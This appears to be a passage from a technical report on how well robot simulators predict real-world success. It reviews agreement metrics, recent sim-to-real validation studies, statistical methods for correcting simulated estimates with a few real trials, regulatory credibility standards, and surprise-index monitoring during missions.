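The accuracy of a forecast from rollouts depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. If a drone succeeds in 80% of simulated flights, the operator needs to know whether it will succeed in about 80% of real ones. Researchers study this by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots and comparing the results. Most recent comparisons use robot arms that move objects on a table.

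### Five measures of agreement

- Linear correlation, or Pearson's r, shows how close the policies come to a straight line when an analyst plots their simulated success rates against their real ones. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and about 0 if there is no linear relationship.
- Rank correlation, or Spearman's ρ, is the same calculation with ranks in place of success rates. It is 1 if the simulator puts all the policies in the right order.
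- Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) counts ranking mistakes according to how much they matter.
- The average error in success rate is the average gap between the simulated and real rates, in percentage points. Keeping the plus and minus signs gives the bias, which shows whether the simulator tends to overstate or understate success.
- Run-by-run agreement is the share of individual runs that end the same way in both settings from the same starting conditions.

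Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, give the formula for MMRV:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, counting only pairs that the simulator orders differently from reality

Here xᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and N is the number of policies. For each policy, the analyst finds the worst ranking mistake that involves it, measured by the difference in real success rate between the two misranked policies, and then averages these values over all policies.

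Suppose three policies really succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and three imaginary simulators get them wrong in different ways:

| Simulator | Simulated rates | r | ρ | MMRV | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 12 points to every rate | 42%, 62%, 82% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 points |
| Halves every rate | 15%, 25%, 35% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 points |
| Swaps the best two policies | 30%, 70%, 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 13 points |

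Either of the simulators with a correlation of 1 can identify the best of the three policies, but that correlation doesn't ensure that the policy meets an operator's requirement of an 80% success rate. The simulator that adds 12 percentage points puts the best policy's success rate at 82%, so an operator relying on it would deploy a robot that succeeds only 70% of the time.

### High correlations with large errors

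SimFoundry builds a simulated copy of a real scene from a single video. Ranawaka and colleagues tested it on seven tasks, with three to five policies per task and 25 runs of each policy in both settings. On average, r was 0.911 and MMRV was 0.018. They also ran the same policies in PolaRiS, an earlier system for reconstructing scenes. The average errors below come from their published success rates:

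| Task | Policies | SimFoundry: r | SimFoundry: average error | PolaRiS: r | PolaRiS: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 3 | 0.88 | 47 points | 0.50 | 77 points |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 3 | 0.92 | 39 points | 0.82 | 45 points |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 0.91 | 21 points | undefined | 23 points |
| Serve fruit | 5 | 0.96 | 8 points | 0.48 | 22 points |
| Put a cup in a bowl | 5 | 0.91 | 15 points | −0.40 | 43 points |
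| Put a marker in a cup | 5 | 0.995 | 2 points | 0.51 | 62 points |
| Clear a table | 5 | 0.81 | 10 points | −0.04 | 11 points |

A higher correlation does not necessarily mean a smaller error. SimFoundry has a higher r for the drawer task than for clearing a table, but its average error on the drawer task is about four times as large. One policy stacked the dishes in all 25 real runs but in only 34% of the simulated ones. The MMRV for dish stacking is still 0, because the only two policies ranked incorrectly in simulation both succeeded in every real run.

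The smallest error in the table is partly luck, because even a perfect simulator would show an average error of about 8 points for the marker-and-cup task with 25 independent runs each in simulation and in reality.

In PolaRiS, every policy failed every time at throwing away trash, so the success rates didn't vary and r couldn't be calculated. For the cup and bowl, the policy that did worst in reality had the highest success rate in PolaRiS. But Ranawaka and colleagues rebuilt the scenes for PolaRiS themselves and skipped the short round of extra training on simulated data that its developers recommend. A policy they tried with that training succeeded more often. The comparison therefore shows how PolaRiS performs with policies that haven't had this training, and may understate how well it performs when used as intended.

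Ranawaka and colleagues raised the correlation between simulated and real outcomes on the three hardest tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated runs partway through. For the drawer task, they opened the simulated drawer in advance, and one policy's simulated success rate rose from 4% to 52%, close to its real rate of 48%. But the real robot had to open the drawer itself, so the two rates describe different tasks. Their closeness is not evidence that the simulator predicts success on the full task.

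### Simulators that lean one way

Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, also reconstructed a workspace from video. They compared three policies on two tasks, with 15 trials of each. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. It understated the real success rate by 7 to 14 points in five of the six comparisons and matched it in the sixth.

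With 15 trials, a gap of 7 to 14 points is a difference of only one or two runs. If the simulator had no bias, all five gaps would fall in the same direction about 6% of the time, so the evidence that it understates the robot's performance is suggestive at best. Understatement is usually the safer error for an operator, although it can keep a usable robot out of service.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) compared robot policies' scores in a learned video model with their real scores. They tested four kinds of policy, including versions saved partway through training, from 20 starting positions on each of four tasks. Simulated and real scores had a strong positive correlation on every task, but on three of the four the policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator. The starting positions all came from the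 range covered by the model's training data, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar layouts.

### A correlation of 0.989, and what it measures

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report one of the highest correlations in this group of studies. They ran eight policies in a learned video model, starting from the first images of real trials in RoboArena, a shared benchmark for robot arms. A vision-language model scored the 4,186 resulting videos. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their RoboArena leaderboard scores.

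For these scores, the judge rated each video from 0 to 5 and gave partial credit when the video model broke down, for example 3 points if it failed just as the robot touched the right object. This is reasonable for comparing policies, because otherwise a policy would lose points for the simulator's mistakes. When Jeon and colleagues used the plain success rate instead, the correlation fell to 0.901, or 0.876 with a different judge. These lower figures are more relevant to an operator, who usually cares about success. However, they still compare simulated success with a leaderboard score and do not show how far the simulated rate is from the real one.

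Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and a disaster site. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, which records how the policies did in their original, ordinary surroundings. The policies therefore kept roughly the same order when the background changed, but nobody has checked how any of them would do in a real mine.

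### Agreement depends on what changes

Operators often want a forecast because something about the mission is new. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot arm under four kinds of change: scene appearance, instruction wording, object layout, and the objects themselves. The comparison covers five policies on nine tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

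Averaged over the types of change tested, the correlation (r) between simulated and real results was 0.785 for the simulator REALM, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.402 for SIMPLER, which did not cover new objects. In VLA-Arena, r was 0.987 when the wording changed but 0.241 when the appearance changed. New layouts lowered performance most in VLA-Arena, whereas unfamiliar objects lowered it most in reality, so an operator who relied on that simulator might have prepared for the wrong problem.

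A separate test in REALM replaced a banana with corn, a carrot and three other objects. The success rates changed, but the policies ranked in the same order. The stable ranking helps a developer compare policies, but an operator would need a new forecast for each object.

The study also found that a moderate amount of extra training in REALM raised its average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878, while too much was harmful. The drawback for an operator is that the policy that runs in the simulator is then no longer the one on the robot.

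### Invented successes

Averages can also hide mistakes in individual runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, checked 240 runs one by one. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks. Two video models, DreamTrue and the older Ctrl-World, then predicted the outcome of each recorded sequence of actions. People who did not know which model had made a video judged whether it showed a success.

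| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Runs with the right result | 84% | 90% |
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Bias | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |

This study compares the video models with another simulator, RoboTwin, so its figures measure how well the models reproduce RoboTwin, not reality. The test was also easier than a full rollout because the video models replayed fixed actions, so no policy had to react to a faulty image.

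DreamTrue's small bias depends on the mix of policies. It predicted the wrong outcome in 23 runs, but the 12 false successes and 11 false failures almost cancelled out. It predicted success for 88.5% of the runs that succeeded in reality and 8.3% of those that failed. At those rates, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed in 0.885 × 90% + 0.083 × 10% = 80% of runs, and one that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed in 16%. A simulator that is unbiased on average can therefore still understate the success rates of the best robots and overstate those of the worst.

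Li and colleagues attribute invented successes to the training data, because recordings of robots mostly show successful demonstrations. A model trained on few missed grasps may learn that objects rise whenever the gripper does. The team generated videos of altered actions, including ones that miss the object, and trained DreamTrue further with a program that penalises impossible results. In a separate test with 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos in which people saw a faulty interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

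### How a few policies can produce a high correlation

A simulator whose results are unrelated to real performance will still rank three policies correctly one time in six. If the simulated and real rates are normally distributed, the correlation (r) between them will exceed 0.9 by chance about 14% of the time with three policies and about 0.1% of the time with eight.

Confidence intervals show how uncertain these correlations are. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r across N policies is calculated by taking z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(N − 3), and converting the two results back to correlations. For RoboWorld's eight policies, the correlation of 0.989 has an interval from 0.94 to almost 1, and the correlation of 0.901 for success rates has an interval from 0.54 to 0.98. In the comparison of three simulators, REALM's best correlation for a single kind of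 change was 0.882 with five policies, and its interval runs from about 0 to 0.99. For DREAM's three policies, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no interval.

One very bad policy can have the same effect as a small sample. Suppose five policies have real success rates of 0%, 60%, 62%, 64% and 66%, and the simulator gives them 0%, 66%, 64%, 62% and 60%. The simulator reverses the order of the four good policies, yet r is 0.99 because the first policy's success rate is far below the others both in simulation and in reality. Spearman's ρ is 0. Researchers often include weak policies on purpose. Sato and colleagues trained one from scratch to cover a wider range of performance, and Wang and colleagues included half-trained versions. Including them is a fair way to test whether a simulator separates good policies from bad ones, but an operator or developer choosing between two good policies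 should look at the correlation among the good ones.

Running only a few real trials also makes the correlation between simulated and real results less reliable. If a robot succeeds in 3 of 5 real trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 15% to 95%. This noise lowers the correlation on average, but also makes it vary more. A researcher who tries several simulators, tasks or scoring rules and reports the highest correlation is therefore likely to report one inflated by chance.

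### Where the gap comes from

Contact is a common cause of mismatch between simulated and real outcomes in manipulation, because an object's simulated mass and friction may be wrong. SimFoundry uses a vision-language model to estimate these values from images. Small errors in shape can also cause a mismatch. In the PolaRiS scenes, a marker could roll away because the reconstructed table was slightly uneven, so Ranawaka and colleagues had to add an invisible flat surface.

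Sensing causes errors when simulated camera images differ from real ones. The simulated images may be too clean, or the simulated camera may be in a slightly different position. A policy that chooses its actions from images can then act differently in simulation than in reality, even if the simulated physics is perfect.

Delays are easy to overlook because many simulators pause while the policy computes its next action. In the real world, a drone flying at 15 m/s with a delay of 0.2 seconds travels 3 m before it reacts.

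Wear makes a robot differ from its simulated model. Suppose a mission uses 55% of a new battery, so the simulator predicts that the drone will finish with 45%. If the real battery has lost a tenth of its capacity, the same flight uses 61% of its full charge, and the drone finishes with 39%, below a 40% threshold.

Other agents may not behave as the designers assumed. The motorcycle gang in the delivery truck example moves according to fixed probabilities, but a real gang might learn the truck's favourite route. The robot may also meet conditions that nobody modelled, such as a road closure or a new power line. The comparisons above are weak evidence about either problem, because researchers usually match the real and simulated conditions as closely as they can, so the gap on an actual mission could be larger than the published one.

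### Policies that profit from the simulator's errors

A policy trained in a simulator can learn to earn rewards by exploiting the simulation's errors. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) documented this by running nine navigation policies in a real laboratory and in a virtual copy built from a scan of it. Simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts that a real robot could not. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. It rose to 0.844 after the researchers turned off the sliding and adjusted other settings.

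Ranawaka and colleagues' results show how much the training data matters. They trained the same robot model, π0.5, in three ways to open a drawer, put a marker inside and close it:

| Training data | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 60% | 20% |
| Real demonstrations only | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 92% |

SimFoundry overstates the performance of the policy trained in simulation by 40 points and understates that of the policy trained on real data by the same amount. A developer comparing the two would therefore choose the wrong one, even though simulated and real results for this task had a correlation of 0.92 when every policy had learned from real demonstrations. In another experiment, a two-armed robot trained only on a simulated copy of the scene succeeded at throwing away trash in 97% of simulated runs and in none of the real ones. An analyst should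 therefore check whether a policy was trained in the simulator used to assess it.

Choosing a policy by its simulated score has a similar effect, even when no policy has trained in the simulator. If 20 policies are equally good and the simulator's errors raise or lower each one's success rate at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the policy with the highest simulated rate will be overrated by about 19 points on average. Running new trials corrects for a lucky batch of rollouts but not for these errors, because the simulator repeats them every time. Only a second simulator with different errors, or a test on the real robot, can reveal that the policy was overrated.

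### Evidence beyond the tabletop

There is much less evidence for the machines in this report's main examples. The navigation study by Kadian and colleagues used a small indoor robot in one laboratory. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for *MolmoSpaces*, a benchmark with more than 230,000 indoor scenes that includes navigation and opening doors. However, the real-world comparison they describe is for picking up objects, so it does not validate the navigation tasks.

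Warner and colleagues tested the commercial truck planner in simulation, with assumed sensor errors. Conlon and colleagues tried their assessment method on a live ground robot, but the simulated GOA scores for the fixed-wing drone have not been checked against real flights. It is unclear whether the tabletop results also hold for these vehicles. A drone touches nothing in normal flight, so contact is not a problem, but wind varies from place to place, and the aircraft study assumed it was the same everywhere.

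Aviation regulators have long required pilot-training simulators to reproduce recorded flight tests within set tolerances. These checks cover how the simulated aircraft responds to its controls, such as how quickly it rolls. A simulator for an autonomous drone could pass all such checks and still predict the drone's success unreliably, because success also depends on how the drone's policy reacts to sensor data.

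### What official rules ask for

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers applied a damage model to a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than those in the model's test data. The standard dates from 2008, and its latest revision, 7009B, from 2024.

The standard judges a simulation's credibility on several separate questions, including where the data came from, whether the program solves its equations correctly, how well the results match reality, how uncertain they are, and how sensitive they are to the assumptions. The original edition graded each from 0 to 4. For the match with reality, a simulation earned a 4 only if its results agreed with real-world data, while agreement with another simulation on simplified problems earned a 2. The standard also requires analysts who use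 a model outside its limits to warn decision-makers. An operator's report could follow this rule by stating, for example, that nobody has checked the simulator in winds above 8 m/s.

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers of automated vehicles use simulation as evidence for approval if they can show it is credible. The regulation lists five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's intended conditions. United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving list the same five properties.

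Neither NASA nor the EU sets a minimum correlation for all simulators. The manufacturer has to compare the simulation with physical tests, identify the parameters that most affect the results, and estimate the remaining uncertainty, which it can then cover with a safety margin. The operator of a light survey drone is not subject to the NASA or EU document but can also add a margin. If test flights show that the simulator overstates the final battery level by up to five percentage points, an operator who needs 40% charge remaining can set the simulated threshold at 45%.

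## Correcting simulated estimates with a small number of real trials

With a few dozen real trials, an analyst can measure a simulator's average error and subtract it, whereas adding a margin to the threshold only allows for the error. This technique, called prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. One early use was classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and a computer vision model labels many more. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to robots in a version called SureSim.

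### Simulated average plus average error

The analyst draws many sets of conditions at random from those expected on the mission and simulates a run under each. The robot then performs real trials under a few of them, also chosen at random. Each real trial forms a pair with the simulated run under the same conditions. If f is a simulated result and Y a real one,

estimate = average of f over N simulated runs + average of (Y − f) over n pairs

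Badithela and colleagues call the second term the rectifier.

Suppose the drone succeeds in 85% of 1,000 rollouts. The analyst also has 40 real flights, each paired with a rollout. The two results agree in 36 pairs, and in the other 4 the simulated drone succeeds but the real one fails. The average difference, real minus simulated, is −4/40, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 75%.

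The correction removes the bias however poor the simulator is. Over many repetitions, the first term averages E[f] and the second averages E[Y] − E[f], so their sum averages E[Y], the robot's true success rate. If every simulated run succeeds, for example, the first term is 100% and the second is the success rate of the 40 real flights minus 100%, so the estimate equals the success rate of those flights.

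A poor simulator does cost precision. If the N rollouts are independent of the pairs, the variances of the two terms add up:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

For a pass-or-fail outcome, let a be the share of pairs in which only the simulated run succeeds and b the share in which only the real one does. Then Y − f is −1, +1 or 0, and its variance is a + b − (a − b)². In the example, the variance of the corrected estimate is 0.85 × 0.15/1,000 + (0.10 − 0.01)/40 = 0.0024, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points. The 40 real flights alone would give a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/40), or 6.8 points.

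Nearly all the remaining error comes from the pairs, so even a million rollouts would only reduce the standard error to 4.7 points. But with 20 rollouts instead of 1,000, it would be 9.3 points, which is worse than without a simulator.

The gain also shrinks quickly as the paired results disagree more. In every row below, the simulator overstates success by 10 points and the estimate is 75%:

| Only the simulated run succeeds | Only the real run succeeds | Standard error | Real flights needed for the same precision without a simulator |
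|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 pairs | 0 | 4.9 points | 79 |
| 5 of 40 | 1 | 6.0 points | 52 |
| 6 of 40 | 2 | 7.0 points | 38 |
| 8 of 40 | 4 | 8.6 points | 25 |

In the third row, the analyst would get a slightly better estimate by ignoring the simulator. The size of the bias is therefore a poor guide to whether a correction will help. A high correlation across policies, which validation studies usually report, is also a poor guide, because the correction depends on how well individual real and simulated runs of the same policy agree. When real and simulated results vary by the same amount, the correction improves the estimate only if the correlation between paired runs is above 0.5.

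The method works for any average, including the average final battery level. A GOA score is a ratio of two averages, so an analyst would correct each average separately and calculate the score from the corrected values. This score would be only approximately unbiased.

### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a Franka Panda robot arm and a copy of its workspace in the ManiSkill3 simulator. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The additional rollouts used up to about 2,100 objects from an existing library.

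One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model they had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box. The researchers gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. To make the paired real and simulated results agree better without extra real trials, they used the same random seed for both. They also averaged 20 simulated runs for each real starting position, moving the object slightly each time.

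| | Tomato policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Additional simulated results | 700 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Correlation between paired scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of the real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real testing saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

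The savings are relative to the number of real trials that would give an equally narrow 90% confidence interval without a simulator. For the tomato policy, SureSim narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of that policy's 60 pairs covered one object tried from five positions, so the experiment used 300 real runs.

The variances suggest that larger savings are possible, up to 48% for the tomato policy and 35% for π0 with four positions. SureSim probably saves less because its intervals are conservative. They maintain their confidence level even in small samples and do not assume a normal distribution. More simulation would not have made up the difference. When the researchers reused the library objects to get up to 50,000 additional results for π0, the interval stopped narrowing at about 5,000.

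The last column of the table covers the three easier positions, where the real arm's average score was 0.983. The arm's results hardly varied, and the simulator could not predict the few poor runs, so the correction doubled the variance of the estimate. This is awkward for operators because the correction helps least with robots that almost always succeed, which are the ones they most want to deploy.

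Another weakness is that the additional objects came from a different collection than the paired ones, although SureSim assumes that both sets of runs come from the same mix of conditions. With four starting positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.772 + (0.825 − 0.820) = 0.777, almost 0.05 below the real average of 0.825. If the additional objects are harder to handle, the estimate describes a harder task than the real arm performed, and comparing the paired runs cannot detect this.

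Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain on a grasping task in *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation*. They estimated the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, from three separate sets of 20 pairs. The real trials alone gave estimates between 55% and 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. The corrected estimates had a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

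Other users would probably not see such an improvement, because real and simulated results disagreed in 19 of the study's 60 pairs. With that much disagreement, the formula gives a standard error of at least 12 points for a corrected estimate from 20 pairs, compared with about 10 for 20 real trials alone. A standard deviation calculated from three estimates is also very unreliable, so much of the reported improvement may be due to chance.

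### Control variates

Prediction-powered inference gives the simulator full weight even when it predicts badly. An older statistical method, control variates, makes the weight adjustable:

estimate = average of Y over the pairs + β · (average of f over the additional rollouts − average of f over the pairs)

Setting β = 1 gives the previous formula, and β = 0 ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight for n pairs and k additional rollouts, β = k/(k + n) · Cov(f, Y)/Var(f). With this weight,

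variance = (1/n) · (1 − k/(k + n) · ρ²) · Var(Y)

where ρ is the correlation between paired results. The expression in brackets is never above 1, so with the ideal weight a useless simulator does no harm. In the drone example with 8 and 4 disagreements, the standard error falls from 8.6 to 6.8 points, the same as for the real flights alone. In the first row of that table, where the simulator was already useful, the improvement is only from 4.9 to 4.8.

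Luo, Yang and colleagues applied control variates to two robots and obtained very different gains. For a self-driving car at intersections, they had 138 real drives, a simulated reconstruction of each, and 781 additional simulated drives. Real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation above 0.9, and control variates reduced the variance of the estimated average distance by 82.9%. Achieving the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation across 200 pairs was 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%.

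They then trained a small model to predict the legged robot's real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training the model took 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance was still only about 6% lower than with real trials alone. Training with 40 pairs gave almost the same result.

Exact pairs are not always possible, because the analyst may not know the precise position of every object in a real scene. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the paired simulation with a neural network that predicts the real result from the starting scene. In a block-stacking test, they first trained the network on 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy, then on 100 real runs. They also photographed 200 real arrangements of the blocks without running the robot. The network's average prediction for these photographs replaces the simulated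 average, and the real runs are used to correct its errors. To keep the correction unbiased, they use each real run to correct only a network that was not trained on it.

The variance was lower at every setting tested than with the 100 real runs alone. For a drone, weather records from days when nobody flew could serve the same purpose as the photographs. The largest gain in the study, 38.4%, came from combining 200 tests of a new driving policy with 5,000 tests of its earlier versions, but the "real" results in that case came from a detailed driving simulator.

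The main risk with control variates is that the confidence interval will be too narrow, because the analyst estimates both the best weight and the variance from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known average, using 100 pairs. When the correlation was high and additional simulations were plentiful, the intervals from the *Sim2Val* method missed the true average more often than their confidence level allowed, while SureSim's did not. An operator who needs a dependable confidence level may therefore have to accept a wider interval.

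*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) allows some bias in the estimate to reduce its variance. The method combines predictions from many different simulators, relying more on those that have predicted the real trials well so far. It uses the combined prediction to give some real trials more weight than others in the average. This reduces the total error if the drop in variance outweighs the added bias.

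Mahboob and colleagues tested the method on a small robot arm that moved a bucket about 10 cm. With 30 real trials, most banks gave a better estimate than the plain average, but a bank whose predictions were skewed to one side did not. The evidence is thin because the 90 test batches were overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials. The researchers also have no guarantee yet of how closely the practical method approaches the ideal one.

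### Bounds that allow for a mismatch

When no real trials are possible before the mission, the analyst can assume a limit on the simulator's error and widen the bounds to match. Vincent and colleagues, whose bounds for a correct simulator appear earlier, calculate how much wider the bounds become.

A number α measures the mismatch between simulation and reality. For any cost x, such as 60% battery use, the share of simulated runs with a cost of at most x can exceed the share of real runs by no more than α. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by no more than α. Better performance in reality than in simulation does not increase α.

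The confidence level of an unadjusted bound falls quickly as the mismatch α grows. For example, with 100 rollouts, the 95% bound on the battery use that 90% of missions will not exceed is the fifth-highest value. Its guaranteed confidence level is Bin(95; 100, 0.9 + α), the chance of at most 95 successes in 100 trials that each succeed with probability 0.9 + α. This is 98% with no mismatch, above the 95% target because the method rounds up to a whole rollout. It falls to 91% when α is 2 percentage points and 56% when α is 5.

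Running more simulations lowers the guaranteed confidence further. With 1,000 rollouts and the same 5-point mismatch, it is practically zero, because the larger sample brings the bound closer to the simulator's value, which is too low for the real robot.

To keep the intended confidence level, the analyst can widen each bound in advance:

- For a failure rate, add α to the bound. After 300 rollouts without a failure, an α of 5 points raises it from 1% to 6%.
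- For the value at risk, calculate the bound at level τ + α. In the battery example, this means using 95% in place of 90%, so the bound becomes the second-highest of the 100 values.
- For the mean and the conditional value at risk, add α to the margin ε. If all 100 rollouts used half the battery, the bound on the mean would rise from 56.1% to 58.6%.

With these adjustments, the bound on the failure rate can never be lower than α, no matter how many simulated rollouts are run. For the average cost of the worst 10% of missions, an α of 5 percentage points means assuming that half of those missions have the worst possible cost. Even if an unlimited number of rollouts all used half the battery, the bound on that average would be 75% of the battery.

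Vincent and colleagues tested the widened failure bounds on the simulated Ant by changing how much its starting state varied. The bounds kept their confidence level whenever the actual mismatch was within α. Both the "simulated" and the "real" runs took place in MuJoCo, so the test doesn't show how large α is for a real robot.

### Where the mismatch figure comes from

Vincent and colleagues suggest basing α on past experience or on a comparison of real and simulated runs, but they acknowledge that choosing it may be difficult.

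A direct comparison takes many real runs. With 40 real flights, the analyst can estimate the shares in the definition of α only to within the margin ε, which is 19 points at 95% confidence. Even if the flights' costs matched the simulated distribution perfectly, the analyst could not claim an α below 19 points, and claiming an α of 5 points would take about 600 flights. An analyst with 40 flights in the mission's conditions could correct the average directly, without α.

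Without such flights, the figure has to come from other tasks, places or robots, which is risky because simulation error can differ between tasks. *WALL-SS* (2026) compares 600 real robot-arm runs with matching runs in a learned video model. The success rate in the video model was 2.8 points too high on average, but 12 points too high at the step of inserting an object. An α of 3 points would therefore be too small for a job that is mostly insertions. In the SimFoundry study, the average error ranged from 2 to 47 points depending on the task.

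The unit of α also causes confusion because it is a share of runs, not an amount of battery. Suppose the simulator overstates every final battery level by 3 percentage points. If the levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 23 points, as in the calm-air flights of the aircraft study, α is about 5 points. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the same error gives an α of 55 points. For a constant error like this, adding 3 points to the operator's threshold is simpler and far less wasteful.

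When nobody can justify a value for α, the analyst can report the largest mismatch between simulation and reality that would leave the decision unchanged. If the operator accepts a failure rate of up to 5% and 300 rollouts produced no failures, the drone still qualifies as long as its real failure rate is at most 4 points above the simulated one. Someone who knows the simulator may find it easier to judge whether the gap is that small than to estimate the simulator's accuracy with no figure to start from. Running 3,000 rollouts without a failure would raise the tolerance only to 4.9 points.

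### Trials from the wrong conditions

A correction measured in one set of conditions may be wrong in another. Suppose 40 paired drone flights in calm air show that the simulator overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points. If 60% of simulated flights in wind succeed, subtracting 10 points gives 50%, which is correct only if the simulator's error is the same in wind. If the simulator overstates success in wind by 30 points, the drone will succeed 30% of the time. The calculated confidence interval does not account for this uncertainty.

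Deliberately choosing difficult conditions causes a similar problem. Luo, Yang and colleagues note that test teams tend to collect data in interesting or safety-critical situations. Liao and colleagues tested a selection method that also departs from random sampling, choosing the real trials predicted to be most informative. If simulators are less accurate in the oversampled conditions, the plain average difference will overstate the error for an ordinary mission. The analyst has to weight each pair to restore the mission's proportions, as in importance sampling.

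Trials run before a software update have limited use afterward because they used the previous policy. They can still help train a predictor like the one in *X4Val*, but the trials that correct the predictor must use the new policy in the mission's conditions.

### Rare failures

Correcting the average success rate also provides little information about rare failures. If the real drone fails once in 1,000 flights, there is a 96% chance that 40 real flights will include no failure. If the paired rollouts all succeed too, every difference is zero, and so is the estimated variance of the differences. The standard error then depends on the rollouts alone and is tiny. The result looks very precise, although a fault missing from the simulator could have appeared in only 40 flights.

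Forty real flights without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 7.2%. A million successful simulated rollouts do not lower that bound unless the analyst assumes that the simulator includes every important way to fail.

Importance sampling can direct the real trials towards dangerous conditions, but uneven weights reduce how much information the trials provide. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it for 50 runs on a real robot. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative, was about 12. *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* estimate only averages and leave measures of the worst outcomes to future work.

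## Keeping the assessment valid once the mission has started

If an operator has no earlier flights in tomorrow's conditions, the first real evidence of the simulator's accuracy comes from the mission itself. Israelsen and colleagues make this point about the delivery truck, whose model can't be tested against reality before its first delivery on a new road network because the test requires logs of actual runs. After launch, the software can compare each observation with the rollouts' predictions and warn the operator when they disagree.

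### Comparing observations with stored predictions

In their 2024 ground robot study, Conlon and colleagues turned this comparison into a method called event-triggered generalized outcome assessment (ET-GOA):

1. Before the mission, simulate it and calculate the confidence score as usual. Store the predicted states for every moment of the mission as well as the outcomes.
2. During the mission, compare the robot's observed state at regular intervals with the stored predictions for that moment, and calculate a surprise index.
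3. If the index falls below a set limit δ, run new rollouts from the robot's current state, store the new predictions and report the new score.
4. Otherwise, keep the existing statement.

The surprise index is the total probability of all values that the model considers less likely than the observed one:

SI(e) = ∫ π(x) dx, over all x with π(x) < π(e)

Here e is the observed value and π is the predicted probability density. An index of 1 means the robot observed the most likely value, and an index near 0 means almost all of the predicted probability was on values more likely than the observed one. For a bell curve, the index is the chance of a value at least as far from the mean as the observed one.

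Suppose the rollouts predict that the drone will have 75% battery halfway through its mission, with a standard deviation of 4 points:

| Battery reading | Distance from the mean | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.5 standard deviations | 0.62 |
| 67% | 2 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| 63% | 3 standard deviations | 0.003 |
| 83% | 2 standard deviations | 0.046 |

With a limit of 0.05, every reading except 73% triggers a reassessment. Even the 83% reading, which is favorable for the operator, triggers one because the index measures only how unexpected a value is. New rollouts are needed to determine whether the mission has become easier or harder.

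A robot usually monitors several quantities. Conlon and colleagues define the model-quality factor of FaMSeC as the lowest surprise index among them, so that averaging cannot hide one bad reading. The designer's choice of quantities limits what the method can detect. If the drone monitored only its position, the method would not detect a battery draining at twice the expected rate as long as the drone stayed on course.

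Even a perfect model causes false alarms. With a limit of 0.05, each monitored quantity triggers a false alarm in 5% of checks, and at least one of three independent quantities does so in 14%. A robot that checks once a second would average about nine false alarms a minute, though they would tend to cluster because successive readings are similar.

### Choosing the trigger limit

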